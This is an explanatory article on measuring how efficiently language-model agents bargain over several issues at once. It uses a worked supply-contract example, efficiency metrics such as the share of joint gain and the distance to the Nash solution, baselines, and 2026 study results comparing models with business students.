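# How close language-model negotiators come to the Pareto frontier in multi-issue bargaining

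## Bargaining over several issues at once

In multi-issue bargaining, the parties settle several terms in one agreement, such as the salary, start date and location in a job offer. It differs from haggling over one price because people rarely care about every term equally or rank the terms in the same order as the other side. When their priorities differ, some agreements are better for both parties than a compromise on each term. Scholars of negotiation have long studied whether people find those agreements. Researchers now run the same kind of study with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models bargain with one another or with people, and a computer calculates the value of each deal and of the best deal available.

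### A worked example

A buyer and a seller are negotiating three open terms of a supply contract: delivery speed, warranty length, and start date. Each side has a private table of points for the possible terms, and its ideal contract is worth 100 points.

| Issue | Buyer's points | Seller's points | What each side wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 60 | 30 | Buyer: fast. Seller: slow. |
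| Warranty | 30 | 60 | Buyer: long. Seller: short. |
| Start date | 10 | 10 | Both: the earliest date |

Payoffs are linear, so a party that gets half of what it wants on an issue earns half the points for it. Its total payoff is the sum of its points on the three issues. Neither party sees the other's table, so neither knows that they agree about the start date. Each also has an alternative (another supplier or another customer) worth 30 points. Those 30 points are its *reservation value*, the payoff below which it is better off walking away.

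Let *d* stand for how far delivery goes the buyer's way, from 0 to 1, and *w* for the same on warranty. Let *s* be 1 if the contract starts on the earliest date and 0 if it starts on the latest. Then:

Buyer's payoff = 60*d* + 30*w* + 10*s*

Seller's payoff = 30(1 − *d*) + 60(1 − *w*) + 10*s*

The obvious compromise is *splitting*, which means settling each issue near the middle, however much it matters to either side. If *d*, *w* and *s* are all one half, the buyer gets 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 and the seller gets 15 + 30 + 5 = 50.

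Settling every issue at the midpoint looks fair but wastes points. If the seller then gives up a tenth of the range on delivery and the buyer gives up a tenth on warranty, the buyer gains 6 points on delivery and loses 3 on warranty, while the seller loses 3 on delivery and gains 6 on warranty. Both are 3 points better off. They can repeat the exchange until delivery is wholly as the buyer wants it and warranty wholly as the seller wants it, when each has 65 points. Giving way on an issue one values less in return for gains on an issue one values more is called *logrolling*.

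The start date is still in the middle. Moving it to the earliest date gives each side 5 more points, for a total of 70 each. Both gain because the start date is a *compatible issue*, one on which both parties want the same outcome, though they may not know it.

The two contracts are worth 100 and 140 points in total. The untaken trade accounts for 30 points of the difference, and the unnoticed shared interest in the date accounts for the other 10. Because the payoffs are sums, the order of the two changes doesn't matter. Fixing the date first gives each party 55 points, and the trade then raises both to 70. To make the trade, the parties must find out who cares more about which issue and then concede something of value. Fixing the date only requires someone to notice that both parties want the same one, which human negotiators often fail to do.

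The *joint gain* from a deal is the parties' combined payoff minus what they would get in total by walking away. Here each party gets 30 points by walking away, or 60 in total, so the midpoint contract has a joint gain of 40 and the better one a joint gain of 80.

### The Pareto frontier

The (70, 70) contract lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of possible deals that no other possible deal dominates. One deal dominates another if it leaves at least one party better off and neither party worse off.

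In the example, any contract with a start date later than the earliest is off the frontier, since both sides would prefer an earlier date. So is any contract in which delivery does not yet fully favor the buyer and warranty does not yet fully favor the seller (*d* below 1 and *w* above 0), because the parties can still make the exchange described above, which raises both payoffs. Contracts on the frontier therefore have *s* = 1 and either *w* = 0 or *d* = 1.

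That leaves two straight segments. On the first, the warranty stays at the seller's ideal while delivery moves from the seller's ideal to the buyer's. The payoffs (buyer first) go from (10, 100) to (70, 70), so the buyer gains two points for each point the seller loses. On the second, delivery stays at the buyer's ideal while the warranty moves from the seller's ideal to the buyer's. The payoffs go from (70, 70) to (100, 10), so the seller loses two points for each point the buyer gains.

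At each end of the frontier, one party gets only 10 points and would reject the deal because it can get 30 elsewhere. On the first segment, the buyer reaches 30 when delivery is a third of the way toward its ideal, at (30, 90). Similarly, the seller falls to 30 at (90, 30). Both sides would therefore accept the part of the frontier that runs from (30, 90) through (70, 70) to (90, 30), though at either end of this range one party is indifferent between signing and leaving.

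| Contract | Buyer | Seller | Joint gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle on all three issues | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle on delivery and warranty, earliest date | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Delivery to buyer, warranty to seller, middle date | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Delivery to buyer, warranty to seller, earliest date | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Delivery to seller, warranty to buyer, earliest date | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Delivery one third to buyer, warranty to seller, earliest date | 30 | 90 | 60 |

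The fifth contract in the table is also a trade across issues, but it is worse for both sides than splitting because each party wins the issue it cares less about. Swapping concessions helps only if the swap goes in the right direction. That direction depends on both parties' payoff tables, and each negotiator has seen only its own.

### Creating value and claiming it

Going from (50, 50) to (70, 70) creates value, and dividing that value between the parties is called claiming value. Both terms, now standard, appear in the title of a chapter by Lax and Sebenius (1986), "The Negotiator's Dilemma: Creating and Claiming Value". Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) express the distinction in symbols in *PieArena*, a test of language-model negotiators built on business-school cases. A party's surplus is its payoff minus its walk-away payoff, *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, and the joint gain is *P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂.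 Creating value raises *P*, while claiming value shifts a party's share of it, *s*ᵢ/*P*.

In bargaining over a single price, *P* never changes, because whatever the buyer saves, the seller loses. The two sides can only claim value. With several issues, claiming can also change the size of the joint gain. At (30, 90), the seller has claimed the whole joint gain, but that gain has shrunk from 80 to 60 because the buyer gave up delivery terms that it valued at twice what they were worth to the seller.

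That contract is still on the frontier. A deal can be efficient in the economist's sense and still be badly lopsided, and the buyer would prefer the wasteful midpoint contract, which gives it 50 points, to an efficient one that gives it 30. But two parties at (50, 50) can do better together by moving to the stretch of the frontier from (50, 80) to (80, 50). The Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa built a procedure on this. After the parties reach a deal by themselves, they ask a neutral analyst to look for a contract that both prefer, and neither can end up worse off than under the original deal. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), Raiffa calls the result a post-settlement settlement.

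Creating value and claiming it also interfere with each other. A buyer who admits that delivery matters twice as much as warranty makes the trade possible, but also shows the seller which concession it can demand the most in return for. If the seller also guesses the buyer's reservation value, it can concede a third of the way on delivery and nothing on warranty, and the buyer will have no better option than to accept. Raiffa distinguishes full, open, truthful exchange, in which the parties tell each other everything, from partial exchange, in which they tell the truth but hide their bottom lines. Partial exchange is enough in the example, because the parties can find both the trade and the shared date by describing their priorities honestly, without revealing that they would settle for 30.

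### Where the ideas come from

The terms "distributive" and "integrative" bargaining come from the study of labour relations. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (Walton and McKersie, 1965) describes four kinds of activity in talks between unions and employers. Distributive bargaining is competitive behaviour meant to influence how the parties divide limited resources, and integrative bargaining is activity that increases their joint gain. The other two concern the relationship between the sides and the bargaining within each side. Later writers often treated the first two as a choice between a good style and a crude one. In *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (2015), Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar object that Walton and McKersie meant them as the ends of a spectrum, and that hardly any negotiation is purely one or the other. The warranty clause in the example supports this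 view, because the parties can both trade it and fight over it.

*Achieving Integrative Agreements* (Pruitt, 1983) describes logrolling as one of several ways to reach an integrative agreement, which reconciles the parties' interests and so yields high joint benefit. The parties can also enlarge the resources on the table, compensate a concession with something unrelated, make a concession less burdensome, or invent a new option that serves the interests behind both sides' demands. Pruitt adds that the last two usually require knowing why the other side wants what it asks for. Most of these methods are unavailable in an exercise with a fixed list of issues and a fixed menu of settlements for each, which is the kind that researchers can score exactly. Such an exercise tests whether negotiators trade well among the given options and notice where they agree, but it doesn't measure the separate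 skill of inventing better options.

Much of the arithmetic of bargaining over several issues comes from Raiffa, whose 1982 book, *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, has a part on two parties with many issues. The later supplement traces joint gains mainly to differences in how the parties value the same terms. Parties who disagree about the odds of some event, or who differ in patience or risk tolerance, can also write a contract that each thinks favourable. In his essay *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa imagines two countries with a hundred issues to settle in four clusters, including economics and security. He argues that if the countries weight the clusters differently, they may do better with a treaty that does not balance their gains within each cluster. He also notes that 25 economic issues alone may allow millions of agreements, most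 of them inefficient.

Raiffa gave his students a scored table and an exact reservation value and had them bargain as agents for someone else. Every pair had the same problem, but the final contracts varied widely, which surprised him. He likened the exercise to duplicate bridge, in which many tables play the same cards and the players can compare results.

### The usual experiment

Experiments with language models follow the same plan. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiate a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues, each with five possible levels. Each agent sees the list of issues, its own table of points, its own reservation value and the conversation so far. On each turn, it writes a message in ordinary language, proposes a complete package and decides whether to accept the other agent's standing proposal. The negotiation ends in a deal when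 either agent accepts.

Li and colleagues design the payoff tables so that both sides can gain by trading across issues. Two of the five issues carry unequal weights for the two sides, as delivery and warranty do in the example. A third is compatible, meaning that both sides want the same outcome. The fourth matters equally to both sides, but they want opposite outcomes, so one side's gain is nearly always the other's loss. The fifth carries little weight for either. Points sum to 100 for each side, and reservation values are 30 percent of the maximum. Li and colleagues also check that every scenario contains some deals that both sides should accept. They instruct the agents to describe their priorities truthfully in half the design and permit them to mislead in the other half.

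Asking for a whole package on each turn matters because it lets the parties logroll, trading a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes three ways to handle several issues. The parties can discuss them all as one package, take them in sequence with no going back, or settle each independently. Settling each independently amounts to holding several single-issue negotiations side by side, so the parties can't logroll across them.

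*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) pairs a hiring manager with a job candidate and likewise has each agent send a message and a structured proposal. Zhu and colleagues let the parties write freely for up to six rounds, and their job-offer cases combine a continuous sum of money with terms chosen from a fixed list. They also include a licensing case in which both sides can gain because they disagree about how likely regulators are to approve the product. The inventor expects approval and the firm doubts it, so a bonus payable only on approval looks valuable to the inventor and cheap to the firm. The researchers first tested each model on a negotiation with no acceptable deal and kept only models that reliably walked away. Without such a check, an agent that accepts any deal would be hard to tell from one that bargains well.

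Most of these designs still assume that points add up across issues. Chang points out that real preferences often do not, since two things together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of people negotiating with an AI system, adds other complications. It uses 16 issues with seven options each, which allows about 33 trillion possible contracts. On some issues the best settlement lies partway along the range, so a negotiator who assumes that more is always better will miss it.

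The experimenters wrote both tables, so a program can compute what any contract is worth to each side without a human judge. Li and colleagues use a program to list all 3,125 possible contracts in a scenario and identify the exact frontier. If the buyer and seller in the example also had five levels for each issue, they would have 125 possible contracts. Nine of those would lie on the frontier, and five of the nine would be acceptable to both.

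## Measuring how far a deal lies from the frontier

A program that has listed every possible contract can easily check whether a deal lies on the frontier. Measuring how far a deal falls short is harder. Researchers calculate the share of the possible joint gain that the parties got, or the distance between their payoffs and those of an efficient contract. These measures can rank the same deals differently, and they are hard to interpret without a baseline.

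### Four common measures

The *frontier rate* is the percentage of agreements that lie on the Pareto frontier:

Frontier rate = 100 × (agreements on the frontier) / (all agreements)

Counting the deals that reach the frontier doesn't show how far the others fall short. Suppose the buyer and seller in the supply contract make the whole trade of delivery for warranty but stop a quarter of the way short of the earliest start date. Each gets 67.5 points instead of 70, and their contract counts as a miss, just as one worth 40 points to each would. Some researchers therefore accept deals within a stated margin. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of 0.05, on a scale where the largest joint gain is 1, in a test where models bargain over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals.

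The *share of joint gain* gives partial credit. It divides the joint gain *P* by *P*ₘₐₓ, the largest joint gain any deal could give:

Share of joint gain = *P* / *P*ₘₐₓ

Zhu and colleagues use this ratio as their measure of efficiency.

A deal is also a point on a graph, with one party's payoff on each axis, so researchers can measure the straight line from it to the nearest deal on the frontier. If the parties' payoffs are *u*₁ and *u*₂, and those of the nearest frontier deal are *f*₁ and *f*₂, then:

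Distance to the frontier = √[(*u*₁ − *f*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *f*₂)²]

Or they can measure the distance to one particular frontier deal, the *Nash bargaining solution*. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a reasonable settlement between two parties who can each walk away. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the reservation values, it is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(*u*₁ − *b*₁) × (*u*₂ − *b*₂)

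The product is zero if either party gains nothing over walking away, and for a given total it is largest when the two gains are equal. In the example, the solution is the (70, 70) contract, where each side gains 40 and the product is 1,600. At (50, 80), which is also on the frontier, the gains are 20 and 50 and the product is 1,000. The distance formula is the same as above, with the Nash payoffs replacing *f*₁ and *f*₂.

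*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses this distance to evaluate joint outcomes when a person bargains with an agent. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) instead divides the product achieved by the largest possible product, which gives the midpoint contract 400 out of 1,600, or 25 percent. Not every formula named after Nash subtracts reservation values. Chang multiplies the raw payoffs, so the contract that gives the buyer 30 and the seller 90 scores 2,700 and beats the midpoint, which scores 2,500. With the subtraction, that contract scores 0 and the midpoint scores 400.

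### Scoring the supply contract

The table below scores the six contracts from the worked example. The largest joint payoff is 140 and the largest joint gain is 80.

| Payoffs (buyer, seller) | Share of largest joint payoff | Share of joint gain | Distance to frontier | Distance to Nash solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (50, 50) | 71% | 50% | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| (55, 55) | 79% | 63% | 20.1 | 21.2 |
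| (65, 65) | 93% | 88% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| (70, 70) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| (40, 40) | 57% | 25% | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| (30, 90) | 86% | 75% | 0 | 44.7 |

If *x* is the buyer's payoff and *y* the seller's, every contract on the stretch of frontier from (10, 100) to (70, 70) satisfies *x* + 2*y* = 210. At the midpoint contract, *x* + 2*y* is 150, which is 60 short. Dividing this shortfall by √(1² + 2²) = √5 gives a distance of 26.8. The nearest efficient contracts give the buyer 62 and the seller 74 or, because the example is symmetrical, the reverse. For (55, 55), the shortfall is 45 and the distance is 20.1.

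These figures apply only if the parties can settle anywhere along each range. If each issue had only five levels, the efficient contract nearest the midpoint would be (55, 77.5), 28.0 points away.

The two percentage columns differ because the first uses raw payoffs and the second counts only points above the reservation values. The midpoint contract yields 100 of a possible 140 points (71 percent) on the first measure and 40 of a possible 80 (50 percent) on the second. If the parties had walked away, they would still have scored 60 of 140 (43 percent) on the raw measure, despite gaining nothing from the negotiation.

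The choice of percentage therefore matters, but studies don't always make clear which one they report. Li and colleagues found that the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value, but they don't say whether they subtracted reservation values first. In the example, a loss of 20.5 percent of the raw total would be 28.7 points, or 36 percent of the joint gain.

The share of joint gain also depends on where the experimenters set the reservation values. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) has agents negotiate car purchases with ten terms, and sets each side's reservation value at its payoff from its worst possible contract. In the example, each side's worst contract is worth 0 points to it, so under this rule the midpoint contract's share of joint gain would be 100 out of 140, the same as its raw share.

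Distances depend on these choices too. Cosentino and colleagues rescale each party's payoff so that its reservation value is 0 and its ideal contract is 1. The midpoint contract would then be 0.38 from the frontier with reservation values of 30 points, and 0.27 with reservation values of zero. The contract is the same in both cases, so distances are hard to compare across studies.

### Baselines

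A pair that gets 50 percent of the joint gain may seem to have done half the job. But in the example they could get as much, on average, by picking a contract blindly. Adding the two payoff formulas gives:

Joint payoff = 90 + 30*d* − 30*w* + 20*s*

Over all possible packages, *d*, *w* and *s* each average one half, so the average joint payoff is 90 + 15 − 15 + 10 = 100, the same as the midpoint split. The two are equal whenever payoffs are linear and the levels are evenly spaced. The midpoint split is thus a useful baseline for agents that compromise on each issue without asking who cares more about it.

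An average over all packages includes many that one side would refuse. A stricter baseline is the *random acceptable deal*, a package drawn at random from those both sides would accept. With five levels for each issue, 73 of the example's 125 packages are worth at least 30 points to each side. Those 73 average a joint payoff of 104.7, or 56 percent of the joint gain, so two negotiators who split every issue down the middle would do slightly worse than the average acceptable deal. The other 52 packages average 93.4. Of the 73, five (7 percent) are on the frontier and 17 (23 percent) have the earliest start date.

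A middling score looks worse when measured from a random acceptable deal. If the parties fix the start date and split the other two issues, they get (55, 55), which is 63 percent of the joint gain but only about 15 percent of the distance from the random acceptable deal to the best contract (5.3 points out of 35.3). Li and colleagues use the same baseline, and their agents reached the frontier no more often than random acceptable deals did.

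The lottery has one advantage over real negotiators: the program that runs it has both reservation values, so it never proposes a package that either party must refuse. An agent that beats the lottery has found some trades or noticed some shared interests without that information. Chang describes a simpler alternative, an agent that makes random bids, but its result depends partly on the other party, which can wait for a bid it likes.

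In some scenarios, it is hard to reach an inefficient deal. Chang quantifies this as the average distance from the frontier over all possible outcomes. If that average is small, almost any agreement will look efficient. In some games nearly every deal is on the frontier, so a high frontier rate there is not evidence of skill.

People are a third kind of baseline. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer at the end of a negotiation course. The pairs got an average of 87.4 percent of the joint gain, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points. With 23 pairs, the margin of error on that average is about four points either way. Comparing a model with human pairs shows whether it does as well as trained people on the same case, but not how hard the case is. To judge difficulty, it would also help to know what an equal split or a random acceptable deal would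 have earned.

### Efficient deals that are lopsided

The last two rows of the table show how differently the measures can rate the same contract. The (40, 40) contract is the worst of the six in every column but the last. The (30, 90) contract lies on the frontier, but it forgoes a quarter of the joint gain and is farther from the Nash solution than (40, 40) is.

The experiment on car purchases produced a milder version of this pattern. In four sets of negotiations using Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, Cosentino and colleagues found that agreed deals were on average 0.05 to 0.10 from the frontier but 0.21 to 0.26 from the Nash solution. The deals left fairly little joint gain unrealized, and most of their distance from the Nash solution came from how the parties divided the gain. A reader who saw only the Nash distances might conclude that the agents had failed to find joint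 gains.

The share of joint gain also has a weakness, because it adds up different people's points. Suppose the experimenters had tripled every number in the seller's table, including its reservation value. The seller's preferences and the contracts on the frontier would stay the same. So would the Nash solution, because tripling one factor triples every product. But the contract with the largest total would now be the one that gives the seller its ideal on delivery and warranty. That contract would be worth 300 points to the seller and 10 to the buyer, who would refuse it.

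Even without such rescaling, the deal with the largest joint gain can be very uneven. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) notes that this deal gives each issue to the party that values it more. If one party values every issue more, it gets almost everything and the other almost nothing. The losing party may then prefer to walk away, so experimenters must decide whether *P*ₘₐₓ should cover all contracts or only acceptable ones. If the buyer in the example could get 75 points elsewhere, it would reject (70, 70), which has a joint gain of 35. The best acceptable contract would be (75, 60), with a joint gain of 30.

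### When the parties can transfer money

Many contracts include a price, and money changes what counts as efficient. In the setup that Liu and colleagues use, the buyer's payoff falls by one dollar for every dollar of price and the seller's rises by one dollar. When the two payoffs are added, the price cancels out. The largest joint gain is then:

*P*ₘₐₓ = (buyer's base value − seller's base cost) + the best combined value of each non-price term

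For each term, such as delivery speed or lease length, one adds the buyer's and seller's values for each option and takes the highest total.

Under these conditions, a deal that falls short of *P*ₘₐₓ can't be efficient, provided the price can move far enough. Suppose the parties to the supply contract can also pay each other, at one dollar per point. From (30, 90), they could switch to the (70, 70) contract and have the buyer pay the seller 30 dollars. That would leave both better off, at (40, 100), so (30, 90) is no longer on the frontier. The new frontier is a straight line on which the payoffs add up to 140. A deal's distance from that line is its shortfall in joint gain divided by √2, so this distance and the share of joint gain always rank deals in the same order.

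Even when the parties can exchange money, an efficient deal can divide the gain unequally. Liu and colleagues count a contract as both fair and efficient if it is within their margin of the frontier and the product of the two parties' shares of *P*ₘₐₓ is at least 0.20. The highest possible product is 0.25, from an equal division. On the frontier, a product of 0.20 means that the party with less gets about 28 percent of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, came within the margin in 21.2 percent of its agreements, more often than any of the other four models, but only 8.5 percent of its agreements met both conditions. GPT-5.4, released a month later, came within the margin in 14.5 percent of its agreements and met both conditions in 8.1 percent, almost as often as Claude.

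### Counting failed negotiations

An average over agreed deals leaves out the negotiations that collapsed. If a failed negotiation counts as zero joint gain, then:

Average over all negotiations = agreement rate × average over agreed deals

A model that agrees only to the easiest deals can have a high average efficiency on those deals and still leave most of the possible gain unclaimed. This problem predates language models. In *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, Tripp and Sondak (1992) examined impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as measures of how well people negotiate.

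Leaving out negotiations without a verified deal can reverse a comparison, as Zhu and colleagues' results show. They tested each model in 20 negotiations against a copy of itself and averaged only over the deals they could verify. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 75.4 percent of the joint gain on 20 verified deals. When the researchers added prompts that made the model track the other side's priorities and plan each turn, its average rose to 86.0 percent, but on only 12 verified deals. If the other eight negotiations count as zero, the second average falls to 51.6 percent, well below the first. Counting them as zero is the harshest method, since a deal can also go unverified because the two final reports don't match.

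Liu and colleagues report both kinds of average for the five models they tested. Among agreed contracts, the models got 57 to 67 percent of the largest joint gain. When the researchers counted failed negotiations and deals below someone's reservation value as zero, the range fell to 29 to 54 percent. At most 8.2 percent of any model's negotiations ran out of time, so most of the drop probably comes from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal. Three quarters of the 160 tasks involve several buyers or sellers, so these figures don't describe two-party bargaining alone.

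*TERMS-Bench* (2026) scores one agent's gain rather than the joint gain. It reports the agreement rate, the average score over agreed deals and the overall average score separately. It calculates all three only for negotiations in which some deal would benefit both sides, because otherwise walking away is the right result. Loss-making agreements count as negative, so an agent can't improve its overall score by accepting every offer.

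Zero is the right score for a failure only if the measure subtracts reservation values.

### Why self-interested agents may fall short

A pair that falls short of the frontier has not necessarily bargained badly, because neither party has seen the other's payoff table. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, about a game in which three players trade colored chips. They compute the best allocation from everyone's private values and call it an upper bound that players are unlikely to reach. Even agents programmed to estimate the other players' values from each accepted or rejected offer achieved only 74 to 80 percent of that bound.

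A theorem proved by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983 explains part of the difficulty. It concerns a seller who owns a single indivisible good and a potential buyer. Each knows what the good is worth to them, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade makes sense. Both care only about their expected gain in money. If both act in their own interest, both are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money, then no bargaining procedure can produce a trade in every case where the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

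Negotiators miss some worthwhile trades because each party does better by misstating what the item is worth to them. A buyer who would pay 60 dollars has a reason to act as if 50 were the limit, since that may lower the price. When the seller needs 55, the trade falls through even though both would have gained from it. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the best possible procedure leads to a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. On average, the parties get 27/32 (about 84 percent) of the gains that full information would allow.

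The theorem is about trade in one good and doesn't limit how efficient negotiations over several issues can be. The inefficiency it describes is a missed sale, whereas the waste in the supply contract comes from the terms of a deal the parties do sign. The theorem also concerns what a procedure can guarantee across all possible values, so a particular pair can still reach the frontier. Finally, it assumes that the parties will mislead each other when it benefits them, which may not hold for agents instructed to describe their priorities truthfully.

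When there are several issues, the buyer in the example could be similarly tempted to pretend to care a great deal about the warranty, then demand something in return for giving it up. If the seller believes this, it may conclude that it would have to concede too much to get the buyer to drop the warranty, and the trade that would have helped both never happens.

One way to allow for private information is to compare a model with simulated agents that have the same information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, does this with a Bayesian benchmark, in which each simulated party acts on probabilities about what it can't observe. The study scores the models and the benchmark as percentages of the gain available under full information. The benchmark's shortfall estimates the loss due to private information, and any further shortfall is attributed to the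 model. The study also discounts the gain for every round the parties take, so the same deal scores lower the later it is reached.

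## How much of the possible joint gain two agents capture

In three studies from 2026, agents captured average shares of the largest possible joint gain ranging from 57 percent to more than 99 percent. The lowest average came from an open-weight model bargaining over purchases and rentals, and the highest from Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreeing on the size and price of a single order. Much of the spread seems to come from differences between the tasks, since one model missed a quarter of the gain in a job negotiation but got nearly all of it when ordering stock. In a fourth study, agents that wrote contracts in ordinary language came close to the Pareto frontier when nothing could go wrong, but often fell well short of it when a lot could go wrong.

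### A job offer, with students for comparison

The job-offer negotiation that Zhu and colleagues gave to 23 pairs of business students allows the most direct comparison with people, because the models faced the same payoffs. A recruiter and a candidate settle the salary, bonuses, start date, location, assignment and benefits such as vacation. The recruiter wants lower pay and an earlier start, and the candidate wants the opposite, but their interests coincide on some terms. Each model negotiated 20 times against a copy of itself, so the joint gain reflects the ability of a single model. A deal counts as verified only if the two agents' final reports match on every term and the contract stays within fixed limits, such as a cap on bonuses.

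The researchers started with 326 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, and 232 responded reliably. They ran each of these six times on the case that has no acceptable deal, and 149 walked away every time. They then ran those 149 six times each on the job offer, and 20 reached a verified deal in every run that left both parties above their reservation values. The researchers dropped some models that had become unavailable or unstable, were too slow, or nearly duplicated another model, and added newly released ones, for a final list of 13. The versions with dates in their names are from April to December 2025.

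This screen ignored how much joint gain the agents found, so it did not select directly for efficient deals. But the averages cover only models that can usually close this negotiation, which most of the 149 could not do reliably. Passing also took some luck. A model that closes 80 percent of its negotiations would close all six in the test about one time in four, and two of the final 13, ERNIE 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini, later reached a verified deal in only 16 of 20 runs.

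The table covers runs without the planning prompts, which the researchers tested separately. The third column averages over runs that ended in a verified deal, and the fourth averages over all runs, counting those without a verified deal as zero.

| Model | Verified deals (of 20) | Share of joint gain, verified deals | Share of joint gain, all runs | Compared with students (87.4%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
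| GPT-5 | 19 | 96.0% | 91% | Higher |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 95.3% | 95% | Higher |
| Grok 4 | 18 | 94.3% | 85% | Higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 92.4% | 88% | No clear difference |
| Grok 3 Mini | 16 | 90.2% | 72% | No clear difference |
| Grok 3 | 19 | 85.4% | 81% | No clear difference |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 84.2% | 76% | No clear difference |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 82.2% | 78% | Lower |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 | 81.4% | 65% | Lower |
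| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 80.5% | 72% | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 80.0% | 76% | Lower |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 19 | 78.0% | 74% | Lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 75.4% | 75% | Lower |

The last column comes from a Mann–Whitney rank test, which pools a model's verified deals with the students' deals, ranks them by joint gain and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. With 13 such tests, a few differences could look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. Three models did significantly better than the students, six did significantly worse, and four showed no significant difference.

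Some of these differences are large. A randomly chosen GPT-5 deal has a larger joint gain than a randomly chosen student deal about 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure is about 8 percent. GPT-5.2 averaged five points more than the students, but the difference narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.059 against a cutoff of 0.05. Grok 3 and the students did not clearly differ, but with samples of 19 and 23 deals, this is weak evidence that they are equally good.

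The tests compare each model with the students, so the order of the models is less certain. Twenty runs are enough to separate GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.5, which is 16 points behind, but not from GPT-5.2, because that gap of 3.6 points is within the margin of error. Counting failures as zero also changes the order, putting Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5 and dropping Grok 3 Mini from fifth place to near the bottom.

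Claude Opus 4.5 was unusually consistent. Its average and median deals were both worth 80 percent of the joint gain, and the margin of error on the average was only 1.2 points. It therefore seems to fall short regularly, rather than because of a run of bad negotiations. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all had a median of 96.5 percent, which suggests that they often sign the same contract, or contracts of equal value.

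Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the low scores. In two other multi-issue cases, Zhu and colleagues checked whether each model could calculate its own payoff from the final contract. The model o4-mini was right 95.8 percent of the time but ranks second from the bottom in the table. Grok 3 was right only 15.3 percent of the time and did about as well as the students. An agent can calculate its own payoff correctly without knowing what the other side would trade for those points.

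The models that create the most joint gain also don't always claim the most of it. The researchers paired different models with each other on those two cases, a second job offer and the licensing agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 58.9 percent of the joint gain, more than any other model, while Gemini 3 Pro took 56.1 percent and GPT-5 took 55.7 percent. A company that chose a negotiator from this ranking might pick a model that claims a large share of the joint gain but does little to increase it.

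Students also negotiated the second job offer, which has seven issues, against GPT-5 with the planning prompts. In 40 deals balanced by role and by who spoke first, the students took 53.8 percent of the joint gain, a lead that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 had a clear advantage when the only issue was the price of a small property, taking 60.3 percent of the gain.

### When money only divides the gain

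When the parties can transfer money, the joint gain depends on the other terms, and in the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* there is only one. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. If *D* is the eventual demand, the expected profits are:

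Buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

Seller's profit = *T* − 30*q*

Here E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer expects to sell, since it can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want. When the two profits are added, *T* cancels:

Joint gain = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − 30*q*

An extra unit costs 30 dollars to make and sells for 60, so it is worth making if the buyer has at least an even chance of selling it. If demand follows a normal distribution, the best order is therefore the average demand, 80 or 40 units.

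Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played 240 of these negotiations against a copy of themselves. The wider program, which also paired different models and varied the prompts, included 9,840 negotiations. The agents knew the payoff formulas and the possible levels of demand, and had up to ten rounds to agree. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

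That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the joint gain changes little near the best quantity. With average demand of 80 units and the study's standard deviation of 10, an order of 70 units yields 95 percent of the largest possible gain, and an order of 60 yields 83 percent. The agents also had no trade to find across issues, because the quantity sets the size of the gain and the other term divides it. A pair can therefore be nearly efficient without either side learning what the other cares about most.

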